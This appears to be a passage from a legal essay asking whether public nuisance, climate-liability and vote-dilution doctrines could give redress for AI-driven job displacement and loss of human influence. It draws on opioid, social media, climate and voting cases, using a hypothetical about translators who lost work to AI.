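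The Ohio Supreme Court barred such claims in December 2024 on different grounds. Two counties had won an order for about $650 million against the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart over the painkillers they had dispensed. A federal appeals court asked the Ohio court whether the state's Product Liability Act allowed the claim, and it answered that the Act had abolished common-law nuisance claims over the sale of products, even if a county asked only for abatement. The ruling interprets one state's statute, so courts elsewhere need not follow it. The Act also defines a product as tangible property, so a company that sells translation over the internet may find it harder to use the Act as a defence.

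In October 2025 another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion in *City of Huntington v. AmerisourceBergen*. Huntington and the surrounding county in West Virginia had lost at trial against three drug distributors, partly because the judge thought public nuisance could not cover the sale of opioids. West Virginia's supreme court had declined to decide whether it could. The Fourth Circuit concluded that state law did not exclude such claims and revived the case. It also accepted that a court could order the distributors to pay for treating the crisis.

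### Paying for a nuisance to end

Damages compensate people for a past loss, while abatement is meant to end a continuing harm. In the simplest case, a judge orders someone to remove an obstruction from a road. When the work is large or many people must do it, a judge may instead make the defendant pay into an abatement fund, which can be spent only on that work. In *ConAgra* the fund was for finding and removing lead hazards in homes, and the cities and counties could not use it to recover what they had already spent.

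A fund is easiest to justify when there is something to remove. Drug treatment looks more like compensation because it deals with the effects of pills that people took years ago, but judges who allow it treat continuing addiction as part of the nuisance. By the same reasoning, a judge might be able to order retraining for displaced workers.

### Social media

New Mexico has won the largest nuisance judgment so far against a technology company for harm to its users. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had violated a consumer protection law 75,000 times, and set the penalty at $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into an abatement fund.

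Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory to argue that a court could at most make it stop the pollution and repair existing damage. Biedscheid used the comparison to rule against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. He found interference with a public right because the harm spread beyond the platforms to schools, hospitals and the police, which had to deal with the children it affected.

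The evidence of causation was statistical. One expert estimated that 26 percent of young people in New Mexico with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media, and that the same was true of 20 percent of middle and high school students with symptoms of anxiety. Nobody had to identify these young people. In the brokerage chatbot example, similar uncertainty defeated the claim of every customer who had to prove her own loss. The figures also covered social media in general, and teenagers in the state used YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's platforms. Biedscheid still held Meta liable as a substantial contributor to the crisis.

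Treatment accounts for $420 million of the fund. The state had proposed a fifteen-year programme, but Biedscheid rejected it because it would have paid for harms that did not yet exist. The fund will support a five-year programme instead, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Biedscheid also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta has said it will appeal, PBS News reports.

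An appeals court may well question the reasoning about schools and hospitals, because almost any injury that many people suffer puts some burden on public services. If that burden were enough, the hundred landowners on the polluted stream could turn their private losses into a public nuisance by asking the county for emergency water. But Biedscheid also relied on the danger to children's health across the state, and New Mexico's statute covers injuries to public health and welfare as well as interference with public rights.

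School districts have made similar claims for the cost of counselling, discipline and absence. Legal Examiner reports that these suits rest on negligence, consumer protection and public nuisance. The first test case, from Breathitt County in rural Kentucky, was one of about 1,200 cases when it settled in May, according to Fortune (2026). The Miami Herald reports that the district received roughly $27 million, with Meta paying $9 million, Snap and ByteDance $8 million each, and Alphabet $2.01 million. Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that by late November YouTube was close to a much larger agreement with districts across the country.

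Other recent results against these companies are less relevant to nuisance. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports a Los Angeles verdict for one young woman's own injuries. The trial judge refused to overturn it (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Bangor Daily News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The defendants in the next Los Angeles trial all settled before it opened (Bansal, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, 2026).

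In August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states about $17 billion (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The deal ended a federal trial of claims by 29 of those states (Jones, *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*, 2026). Because social media companies keep settling, appeals courts have had few chances to decide whether harm to a platform's users can violate a public right.

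### Claims against AI companies

Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI contains ten counts, including one for public nuisance, as The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a list of harms: help for mass shooters, encouragement of suicide, the public humiliation of professionals, the loss of critical thinking skills, and children's addiction to a chatbot that imitates compassion. The list does not include lost jobs. The complaint also notes that builders now build more data centre space than office space, but only as a sign of the AI boom.

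California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, calling it a public nuisance and alleging deceptive claims about safety and models that could put the public at risk (KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). Private claimants have used the doctrine too. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman sued for public nuisance, among other claims, after the company's chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images (National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026)). Her injury is so personal that it is hard to see which common right the company interfered with.

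The eight states that sued OpenAI in October mainly accuse it of making false claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that most of the harms the states describe are physical or could lead to physical harm, such as violence, suicide and dangerous medical advice. The states also mention financial harm, but their example is bad tax advice. None of these lawsuits describes losing work to AI as an injury.

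### Who should decide what the public's rights are

Merrill, a law professor at Columbia, thinks courts should not decide most of these cases. He calls the 1979 definition "a Rorschach blot", because a company cannot tell from it what the law forbids. He asks whether shops commit a nuisance by selling sugary drinks, or phone makers by distracting drivers. Even by the Restatement's own commentary, a judge who goes outside the traditional categories without a statute is "acting without an established and recognized standard". Merrill also objects that states hire private law firms for a share of the winnings, which gives the firms a reason to pursue rich defendants.

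Merrill (2011), in *Is Public Nuisance a Tort?*, argued that a public action should not proceed until the legislature has said what makes someone liable and who may sue. If a state legislature declared the sale of opioids a nuisance, his objection about predictability would disappear, though he doubts that any reasonable legislature would.

Kendrick, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks critics exaggerate the dangers. She argues that public nuisance has long dealt with harmful products and rests on a duty familiar from the rest of tort law, that people who create a risk must take responsibility for it. She sees the doctrine as a second-best response when regulators have failed, companies have deceived them, or ordinary tort law offers no redress. All fifty state attorneys general, of both parties, sued over opioids, which at least suggests that concern about the problem was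 not limited to one judge.

Ordinary tort law offers translators almost no redress, so they meet one of Kendrick's conditions. Her account of duty helps them less, because every new business creates a risk that its rivals will lose money, and the competition cases hold that this risk is lawful. Merrill's objection is therefore stronger here than it was for opioids. A judge hearing a displacement claim would first have to decide that some amount of successful competition was harmful, whereas everyone in the opioid cases agreed that addiction was harmful and the judge had to decide how far a company must answer for it.

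Catherine Sharkey of New York University offers the most promising theory for a purely financial loss. In *Public Nuisance as Modern Business Tort* (2021), she argued that modern business increasingly causes widespread, purely financial harm, and that public nuisance could become the main tort for dealing with it. She recognised that courts would need a framework to limit liability. But she is concerned with risky conduct that leads to such losses, and providing a good translation service is not obviously risky conduct towards anyone.

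*Tort law in the age of regulations* (Sharkey, 2026) gives tort law three roles alongside regulation: deterring harm while rules are still missing, forcing companies to share information, and enforcing existing rules. Forcing companies to share information could be useful even if the state lost its case. During the lawsuit, a judge could order developers to disclose which businesses use their systems for work that people used to do, and economists currently have no data as good. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey) recommends negligence, product liability, strict liability or legislation, depending on the kind of AI and the harm.

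### Which common right displacement might violate

A state that sued over displacement would have to identify the public right that was interfered with. The most obvious candidate is a livelihood, but that is a private interest, even though many people have it. Each translator has her own clients and income, so 100,000 translators are in the same position as the hundred landowners on the stream. Commercial fishermen can sometimes recover after a spill because the public has a right to fish in the sea, but there is no similar public right to find customers who want a human translator.

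Courts have occasionally protected a profession's market while protecting the public. In a 1940 case that Biedscheid cites, New Mexico's supreme court let the state seek an order against a man practising medicine without a licence. Qualified doctors may have gained patients, but the court was concerned about the community's health. A state could similarly ask a judge to stop a company from selling unreliable AI translations of medical instructions. Translators would regain some work, but only because the product was dangerous, and they would lose it again once the product improved.

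A working labour market is a better candidate for a common right. A school leaver benefits from a market in which employers advertise posts and train beginners, and nobody can have such a market alone. English law once treated the fairness of markets as a public concern. Until Parliament abolished the offence in 1844, it was a crime to buy up food on its way to market to resell it at a higher price. This is an imperfect precedent, however, because the offence protected buyers from scarcity and high prices, while AI translation gives buyers more of what they want for less.

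The closest American precedents are discouraging. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court approved an order against the leaders of a railway strike, partly by comparing their conduct to a public nuisance. The common right was the movement of trains and mail, and the order weakened workers' bargaining power. In *City of Cleveland v. Ameriquest* (2010), Cleveland sued companies that had financed subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. It blamed them for a wave of foreclosures that had emptied its neighbourhoods and reduced its tax revenue. A federal appeals court rejected the nuisance claim because too many other people's decisions lay between the financing and the empty houses. AI developers would make the same argument about their clients' decisions to stop hiring translators.

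A judge would also struggle to decide when the labour market had been repaired. A court can check whether lead paint has been removed from a wall, but nobody can say how many junior analysts banks ought to hire. A judge who ordered banks to hire a fixed number would be doing economic planning. A training fund is more realistic, but it would help people adapt to the new market rather than restore the jobs they lost.

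The third candidate, a reliable public sphere, is the most like clean air, because one person cannot have trustworthy public information while everyone else is misled. Voters, juries and buyers all depend on being able to find out what is true. *Public Nuisance for Private Persons* (Dorfman and Dagan, 2023) offers some support for reading the tort broadly. It argues that public nuisance helps to construct a "liberal public sphere", with entitlements that do not depend on owning land.

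In the United States, free speech law would restrict what a judge could order. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that favours free enterprise, points to *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a newspaper as a nuisance. In 1980 the Court also rejected the use of a Texas nuisance statute to ban future film showings. A judge might have more freedom to require labels on AI-generated text, although companies can also object to compulsory statements. Displacement also doesn't necessarily make information less reliable. If accurate AI summaries drive a local newspaper out of business, the town loses its reporters through lawful competition, just as the translators lost their clients.

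A say in public affairs is partly shared, but each citizen has her own vote, and judges usually treat interference with it as a wrong to her. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments and companies will stop depending on people in general. That dependence does belong to everyone, but no court has recognised a right to it. A judge can order officials to reopen a polling station, but it is much harder to imagine an order that would make a government depend on taxes from wages again or stop politicians from following an AI system's advice.

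Timing is a further difficulty. Public nuisance can sometimes apply before any damage occurs. Merrill's *Public Nuisance as Risk Regulation* argues that a central function of public nuisance was to control risks that had not yet hurt anyone. Cities, for example, used it to keep stores of gunpowder away from houses. But Biedscheid limited his order to harms that were already occurring or highly probable, and the gradual loss of influence is still a forecast that experts disagree about.

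Maury's *When Products Interfere* would avoid much of this debate by asking whether a product's interference was unreasonable rather than what sort of right it affected. That approach might have saved Rhode Island's case, because poisoning children is hard to defend as reasonable. It would help translators less, because a judge weighing the harm against the benefits would have to count all their clients' savings as a benefit.

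### A state that sues for its translators

If a state with 3,000 of the translators, who lose $30 million a year to AI, sued the four developers, the attorney general would not need to show a special injury or certify a class. The experts' agreement that AI caused two-thirds of the profession's loss would be much better evidence than it was in the translators' own lawsuits, because the state would not have to identify which translators bore that loss. The developers' market shares might not matter either, because the court in *ConAgra* refused to limit each company's liability to its own share of the problem.

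To establish a public right, the attorney general would probably follow New Mexico and describe the effects on public services. Some translators claim unemployment benefit, and others enrol in state colleges to retrain. Hospitals may also have too few human translators for documents they cannot entrust to AI. This last effect is the most persuasive, because any patient might need such a document. A court that agreed with Rhode Island's or Oklahoma's judges would still see thousands of private losses from the sale of a lawful product.

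If the developers had broken no law, the state would also have trouble showing that they had acted unreasonably. New Mexico's statute applies only to conduct "without lawful authority". The state's common-law rule does not contain those words, but the case before Biedscheid involved 75,000 violations of a consumer law and evidence of suicide and sexual exploitation, whereas the attorney general in the translators' case would have evidence of lower prices.

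Even if the state won, the translators would not recover the $30 million. If 600 of them needed retraining at $15,000 each, an abatement fund could pay the colleges the $9 million cost. Translators who had already paid for their own courses, or had stayed in the profession on half their former income, would get nothing.

The state would have a much stronger case if the developers had knowingly published inflated accuracy figures. False advertising violates consumer protection laws, and the court in *ConAgra* based liability on wrongful promotion. The public danger would be that people relied on bad translations of medicine labels and safety instructions, so the attorney general would not need to invent a right to work. A judge could order the developers to correct the figures. On the assumptions used earlier, a tenth of the lost work would then return to human translators. That work would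 be worth $3 million a year in this state, or $100 million a year if the developers made the correction everywhere. Nobody would have to identify who had lost it, and some of it might go to people who had not yet entered the profession.

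## Climate cases: harm caused by many and suffered by all

Climate change is a widely spread loss that courts have already had to consider. Everyone who drives a car or heats a house adds a little to it, and everyone is exposed to it. People have sued over it for more than twenty years, and since 2015 they have brought more than 80 cases asking large emitters to pay for climate damage or for protection against it. Walker-Crawford, Petkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Constructing the causal chain* that none of these cases has yet succeeded on both the law and the facts.

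### The opposite of a tort

*What climate change can do about tort law* (Kysar, 2011) calls greenhouse gas emissions "the paradigmatic anti-tort". Tort law assumes that one person wrongfully and directly injures another, with nobody else involved. Emissions come from everywhere and do their damage decades later, so in Kysar's view everybody and nobody is responsible. Kysar examines duty, breach, causation and harm, and concludes that claimants are unlikely to win.

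If a power company owed a duty of care to everyone its emissions might affect, it would owe one to the whole world, including people not yet born. Burning coal to make electricity is lawful and useful, so it is hard to call it a breach of that duty. The climate would be almost the same without any one company's emissions, so it is hard to show that one company caused the harm. Floods and storms also happened before there were power stations, so a claimant has to separate out the damage that warming added. Peter (2012), in *A Comment on "What Climate Change Can Do About Tort Law"*, agreed that judges would have to stretch or overcome precedent on every element of the claim.

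The second half of Kysar's argument is more hopeful for people with unusual claims. Judges had often found cases about tobacco, handguns or toxic pollution too large and too political, but Kysar thought a judge who had dealt with a claim about the whole climate might find them manageable. Tort law had changed before, in response to railway and factory accidents in the nineteenth century and to cars and defective products in the twentieth. In *Prods and Pleas* (2011), Ewing and Kysar added that judges should hear climate claims even if the claimants will probably lose, because a lawsuit can push other branches of government to act.

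If Kysar was right, translators might eventually benefit, since a claim over lost work is also exotic. So far there is little evidence for his prediction. Ten years after his article, Oklahoma's supreme court still rejected the opioid claim, partly because it concerned a policy problem. Judge Biedscheid's order against Meta in New Mexico fits the prediction better, but earlier opioid and tobacco litigation probably contributed more to it than any climate case did.

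### How American judges have avoided the question

American courts have mostly disposed of climate claims without deciding whether emitters wronged anyone. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states, New York City and three land trusts sued five power companies that together produced about 2.5 percent of the world's man-made carbon dioxide emissions. They asked for a court order capping those emissions as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court divided equally on whether federal courts could hear the case, so a lower court's ruling that they could remained in place. It then unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Ginsburg held that the Clean Air Act displaced any nuisance claim under federal common law because it gave the Environmental Protection Agency authority to regulate these emissions, even though the agency had not yet set limits for existing power stations.

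Kivalina, an Alaskan village of about 400 people, instead sought damages from about two dozen oil, coal and power companies. The sea ice that shielded the village from autumn storms was forming later in the year, and the coast was eroding. Moving everyone would cost between $95 million and $400 million. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed the case, partly because she saw no realistic way to trace any particular effect of warming to any particular company's emissions. She also objected to being asked to choose which few of the world's emitters should pay. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2012, but on the ground that *American Electric Power* ruled out claims for damages as well as claims for a cap.

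In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued the federal government in 2015 for promoting fossil fuels. *Climate change attribution and legal contexts* explains that they based constitutional claims on specific harms they attributed to more extreme weather. One had left her home because of water shortages, and another had repeatedly fled floods. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that such injuries were concrete enough for standing even though climate change affects everyone. It also accepted that federal policy might have been a substantial cause, since the United States had produced more than a quarter of the world's emissions since 1850.

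The young people lost because the remedy they wanted was a government plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions, and two of the three judges held that designing and supervising such a plan was beyond a court's power. The claimants narrowed their demands, but the appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear it in March 2025. An American claimant can therefore pass the first two parts of the standing test with a loss that everyone shares to some extent and still fail on the third.

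*American Electric Power* left open whether state law might allow what federal common law did not. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon Mobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, for nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and violations of Colorado's consumer protection law. They want money rather than a cap on emissions. They accuse the companies of knowingly concealing the environmental dangers of their activities, according to CU Boulder Today's *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS. What's at stake?* (2026). In May 2025 Colorado's supreme court voted five to two to let the case proceed. It expressed no opinion on the claims' "ultimate viability", according to the Climate Litigation Database.

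The companies asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether federal law rules out state-law claims over interstate and international emissions. The justices took the case in February 2026 and added a question about their own jurisdiction, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority* explains that Boulder had opposed review on the grounds that the Colorado ruling was not a final judgment and that Boulder itself could not have brought the case in federal court. A claimant's weak standing under Article III may therefore help keep its case in a state court willing to hear it.

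Justice Alito withdrew a week before the argument on 5 October, leaving eight justices. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was open. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* reported that the justices seemed reluctant to hold that the Constitution prohibits such lawsuits but doubted whether claimants could sustain them. If the justices split four to four, the Colorado ruling will stand but will not bind other states. The Supreme Court's decision, due before summer 2027, could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). Eight years after Boulder sued, no trial has tested whether the companies caused its losses.

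### Who counts as a victim in Strasbourg

Courts elsewhere have been more willing to adapt a legal concept to a shared loss, though each has adapted a different one. The European Court of Human Rights changed its rules on standing. Heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women, and in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), four elderly women and an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change.

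The court's earlier environmental cases concerned identifiable sources of pollution, such as a factory, so judges could tell fairly easily who lived near enough to suffer. The judges decided that applying those cases directly to climate change would be "neither adequate nor appropriate", in a passage that a Columbia Law School blog discusses. They set a stricter test for individual complaints, requiring each person to show that climate change exposed her to particularly intense effects and that she had a pressing need for protection. None of the four women met that test.

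The association could bring a complaint without showing that any member met the test. It only had to be lawfully established, have protecting people from climate change as one of its purposes, and be genuinely able to represent those affected. The court held that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had not worked out how much carbon dioxide the country could still emit.

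This is nearly the reverse of the American rule in *Summers*, where an association had to identify an injured member. It also fits an argument in *Victims in climate litigation* that climate wrongs harm society without harming any specific individual directly enough to make that person a victim in the strict legal sense. On that view, a court should look for other grounds for standing instead of pretending to find individual victims. A translators' association would find this approach attractive because the association could speak for people who never entered the profession. But the women's association sued a state over its duty to protect people's lives, health and well-being. The ruling doesn't give an association a claim against a company or establish a right to an occupation.

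### A trial that New Zealand cancelled

In *Smith v. Fonterra*, the Māori climate advocate Mike Smith sued six large New Zealand companies, including the dairy company Fonterra, over their emissions. He relied on public nuisance, negligence and a new tort of damage to the climate system. The Court of Appeal threw out all three claims in 2021, but the Supreme Court restored them in February 2024. The judges thought that courts should be willing to develop the law of public nuisance in response to such a large problem, but should hear evidence before deciding how far to adapt it.

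The Supreme Court loosened the threshold for a trial but did not hold the companies liable. According to Verfassungsblog, the trial would have tested whether Smith had suffered sufficient harm, whether the companies had caused it, and what part Māori customary law should play. It was due to begin in April 2027 (New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Climate change tort law change*).

On 18 August 2026, New Zealand's Parliament voted 67 to 53 to pass an act that prevents courts from holding anyone liable in tort for the effects of emissions on the climate, according to a Columbia Law School post. The bar protects the government as well as companies. It also applies to cases that courts had not finally decided (New Zealand Legislation's *Climate Change Response (Tort Liability) Amendment Bill*). The government argued that tort law was "not well-suited" to a problem with so many environmental, economic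 and social factors (Scoop's *Government Brings Certainty To Climate Change Tort Law*).

Ewing and Kysar had hoped that lawsuits would prod legislators into dealing with a problem, but here they dealt with the lawsuit instead. They could point to New Zealand's existing climate legislation, which sets targets for emissions, though targets do not compensate people whose houses flood. The New Zealand Law Society's *Climate Change Response Tort Liability Amendment Bill* (2026) drew a contrast with personal injury, where the country had replaced the right to sue with a code of social legislation.

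Smith has challenged the government's decision to introduce the law. Linklaters' *New Zealand introduces statutory bar on climate change related tort* adds that similar bars have been proposed in Germany and the United States. If a court let a displacement claim go to trial, AI developers could ask for the same protection, with much the same argument that regulators should handle the problem.

### Half a percent of a flood

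Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, below a glacial lake that has grown as the ice melts. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company, for about €17,000, which was 0.47 percent of the cost of protecting his home from a flood. The percentage matched RWE's estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. He relied on a provision of the German Civil Code that lets owners stop interference with their property, which is more often used in disputes between neighbours.

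In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could be liable in principle for its part in such a danger, even on another continent. It did so by loosening the concept of causation. RWE had argued that its emissions could not be connected to one lake in the Andes, and that it should not be liable for any of the danger because so many others had contributed. The court accepted neither argument as a complete defence. Lliuya also did not have to prove that RWE had been careless, because the provision protects property against interference regardless of fault.

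He still lost, because the court's experts put the chance that a flood would reach his house in the next thirty years at about 1 percent, which the judges considered too low to justify protective measures. Their view of liability therefore did not decide the case, and other courts may treat it with some caution. But that view has some support elsewhere. Walker-Crawford and colleagues report that a Swiss court let a claim against the cement maker Holcim proceed in December 2025, and that a Belgian court admitted a farmer's claim against the oil company TotalEnergies in March 2026. The Belgian court has paused its case until a parallel one in France is decided.

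Under the usual test of causation, each of many contributors can argue that the harm would have happened without its contribution. Walker-Crawford and colleagues mention an alternative, under which conduct is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient to cause the harm. Suppose 100 companies each release one unit of a gas, and a flood follows once the total reaches 60. If any one company had released nothing, the other 99 units would still have caused the flood, so no company counts as a cause under the usual test. Under the alternative, every company does, because any group of 60 that includes it is enough to cause the flood, and the other 59 alone are not.

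### From a company's fuel to a measured loss

The Kivalina judge thought it was impossible to trace the effects of warming to a particular company. Researchers in attribution science, which estimates how much each of several causes contributed to an event, now do so routinely. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) estimates how much income the world lost between 1991 and 2020 because of extreme heat caused by 111 fossil fuel and cement producers. It compares the actual world with a simulation that leaves out one company's emissions.

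Callahan and Mankin used public records of each company's coal, oil and gas production to calculate its emissions, including the carbon dioxide released when customers burned the fuel. By this count, Chevron was responsible for 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon between 1920 and 2020. They then ran a simple climate model more than 1,000 times with the world's total emissions, and again without Chevron's. The difference was about 0.025°C, out of more than 1°C of warming by 2020.

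Callahan and Mankin next used 80 simulations from more detailed climate models to estimate how global warming changes local temperatures. They looked at the five hottest days of the year in each region and applied an estimate, drawn from past economic data, of how heat on those days affects growth. Each extra degree reduces a tropical region's growth that year by more than one percentage point, while the effect in temperate regions is modest. They assumed that economies recover within two or three years.

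They concluded that the world economy would be $28 trillion richer without the extreme heat caused by these companies' emissions, with a likely range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's emissions accounted for between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of the loss. The losses were greatest in tropical regions, which had done least to cause the warming. A second study, *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, examined 213 heatwaves and found that 180 producers accounted for about half of the increase in their intensity since the late nineteenth century. Fourteen of those producers contributed as much as the other 166 combined.

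Callahan and Mankin conclude that science is no longer an obstacle to hearing these claims. That seems right for linking a company to a region's losses, though the upper estimate for Chevron is more than four times the lower one. It is less clear for a single claimant, because an estimate of a region's losses does not show which shops or farms bore them, and Walker-Crawford and colleagues note that significant uncertainty remains at that level. The farmer in the Belgian case has filed invoices, selling prices and reports on crop yields to show his own losses.

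A court could also divide responsibility without testing the effect of removing each company's emissions. If warming has tripled the risk of a flood, two-thirds of the risk is due to warming. For $300,000 of flood damage, emitters together would owe $200,000, and a company with 2 percent of emissions would owe $4,000. This method combines Rosenberg's proportionate recovery with market-share liability. Callahan and Mankin warn that courts may be reluctant to accept it in place of the usual causation test.

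### Emissions and displacement compared

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever company emits it, and it mixes with everyone else's. That makes emissions a better case for market-share liability than lead paint or handguns. AI displacement has no equivalent unit. Counting pages translated gives different market shares from counting revenue, and both include translations for tourists who would never have hired a translator. There is also no public register comparable to the emissions records that Callahan and Mankin used.

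Economists could still imitate the last step of that method, much as Llanos-Paredes and Frey did for Google Translate. With good data on who uses which AI system, a researcher might estimate how many jobs a region loses for each increase in use. But this would be another regional average, so the translator, like the Belgian farmer, would still need her own invoices to show what she lost.

Removing one company at a time gives stranger results for AI. Suppose a researcher removes the largest developer from the translators example. Most of its clients would switch to the other three, and the profession might still lose $950 million of the $1 billion, so the calculation would attribute only $50 million to the largest developer. If removing each of the other three in turn attributed another $50 million to them in total, $900 million of the loss would be attributed to no developer. Contributions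 add up more neatly for carbon dioxide, because Chevron's emissions add to the warming caused by everyone else's.

The contrast is partly an effect of the method. Callahan and Mankin held the world oil trade constant when they removed a company, although other producers would presumably have sold some of the oil that Chevron did not. A judge could make the same assumption about AI and treat the largest developer as responsible for every page its system translated in place of a person. The test based on sufficient sets would also help, since any one of the four systems is enough to replace a translator. Causation may even be easier to prove than in climate cases, because there are four developers rather than 111 producers, the losses are recent, and the clients have invoices.

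Customers' choices are also less of an obstacle to liability than they first appear. Most of the emissions attributed to Chevron came from people who chose to buy its fuel and burn it. If a court can hold an oil company liable for those emissions, an AI developer cannot escape liability just because clients chose its product. But the two purchases affect other people differently. A driver's exhaust reaches a stranger's land without the stranger's consent, while a client who switches to AI stops buying from a translator, which the client was always free to do.

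That is why the ruling in Hamm would not help her much. Lliuya owned a house, which German law already protected from interference, so the judges only had to accept an unusually long chain of causes with many contributors. In Judge Hankford's terms, emissions are like stopping the water to someone's mill, while AI translation is like opening a competing mill. Even the lost income that Callahan and Mankin measured is not always a loss the law protects against. A farmer whose crops die in a heatwave has suffered property damage, but a café that loses customers because people stay indoors has suffered a pure economic loss.

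Benefits are harder to separate from losses when the harm comes from AI. Fossil fuels have also made people richer, and Callahan and Mankin did not subtract those gains. But a heatwave destroys crops outright, whereas when a translator loses a fee to AI, her former client keeps much of the money. She may also gain from AI herself, perhaps saving $600 a year on tax and legal advice while her fees fall by $10,000. If she ever established a claim, a court would probably not deduct the $600, because the saving is unrelated to her fees, though such savings would count in deciding whether the developers had acted unreasonably.

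## Loss of influence: whether disempowerment can count as harm

In relative disempowerment, people may lose influence even as they grow richer. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion of goods and services a year, and households buy $70 billion of them. AI raises output to $500 billion. Households now buy $100 billion, while businesses run largely by AI buy most of the rest from one another. At unchanged prices, households can buy 43 percent more than before. But their share of spending has fallen from 70 to 20 percent, so producers have much less reason to care what households want. Kulveit and colleagues warn that economic growth could mask this change. A court that looked only at the households' money would find no loss.

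Judges have occasionally treated lost influence as an injury in itself. In *Ashby v. White* (1703), an Aylesbury cobbler sued the constables who had refused to let him vote, although the candidates he supported had won. Chief Justice Holt argued that violating a right is an injury even if the claimant loses nothing by it. His three colleagues disagreed, but the House of Lords sided with Holt.

Company law has an even closer example. In 1902 a New York bank doubled its capital by selling 5,000 new shares to outsiders. The outsiders paid more than book value, so the assets behind each existing share rose from about $310 to $380. But a shareholder named Stokes saw the voting power of his 221 shares fall from 4.4 percent to 2.2 percent. In *Stokes v. Continental Trust* (1906), New York's highest court held that he had been entitled to buy enough new shares to keep his proportion, and awarded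 him $22,100.

Both men could point to an exact amount of power that belonged to them. Ashby had one vote and Stokes had 221. Nobody owns a defined share of influence over the economy or the state, so a claim for relative disempowerment needs another way to describe what people have lost.

### Votes that count for less

A voter can keep her vote and still lose influence. Suppose a county elects three commissioners, everyone may vote for all three seats, and 70 percent of the voters are white. If white and Black voters always prefer different candidates, the white majority fills every seat. If the county were split into three districts, Black voters who live near one another might form a majority in one of them. Lawyers call the first arrangement vote dilution, because Black voters' ballots are still counted but have less effect on who wins.

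The Voting Rights Act, as amended in 1982, prohibits voting rules that give a racial minority less opportunity than other voters to elect the representatives it prefers. In *Thornburg v. Gingles*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1986, Black voters in North Carolina challenged districts that each elected several legislators. Black people made up 22.4 percent of the state's population, but from 1971 to 1982 they held only two to four of the 120 seats in the lower house at any one time.

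Justice Brennan held that a minority must be large and compact enough to form a majority in a district of its own, that its members must vote alike, and that the white majority must usually defeat the minority's candidates by voting as a bloc. The minority must also show that, under all the circumstances, the political process is not equally open to it. The voters won in four of the five districts before the Court without having to prove that anyone had meant to discriminate.

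*Gingles* let a court act on a group's loss of power using largely statistical evidence. Brennan also noted that politicians who can win without a minority's votes can safely ignore its interests. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about governments that no longer need their citizens' taxes.

However, *Gingles* protected the ability to win seats, and Brennan left open whether a minority too small to win could complain of losing its ability to "influence elections". In 2006 the Court held that Black voters' influence in a district near Dallas did not entitle the district to protection, because they were too few to elect their own candidate. In *Holder v. Hall* (1994), Black voters in a Georgia county with a single commissioner sought a larger commission, on which they might win a seat. They lost because a dilution claim needs a benchmark, and Justice Kennedy found no objective reason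 to prefer one size of commission to another. A judge would find it even harder to say how much influence people should have over an economy.

Supporters of a political party have had less success in court than racial minorities. Wisconsin's Republicans drew a new map of state assembly districts in 2011, and the next year they won 60 of the 99 seats with 48.6 percent of the two-party vote. Twelve Democratic voters sued, relying mainly on the "efficiency gap", which compares how many votes each party wastes. If a district's 100 votes split 60 to 40, the loser wastes all 40 of its votes and the winner wastes the nine beyond the 51 it needed.

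In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gill v. Whitford* (2018), Chief Justice Roberts held that the voters had not proved an individual injury. The lead claimant, William Whitford, lived in a district that was 81.9 percent Democratic and would have been 82 percent Democratic under the map his side proposed. He had lost a better chance of a Democratic majority in the assembly, but Roberts thought the case concerned "group political interests, not individual legal rights". The statewide statistic was the same for Whitford as for a voter whose own district the mapmakers had allegedly rigged, much as the translators' average loss is the same for the poetry translator as for her colleague who translates manuals.

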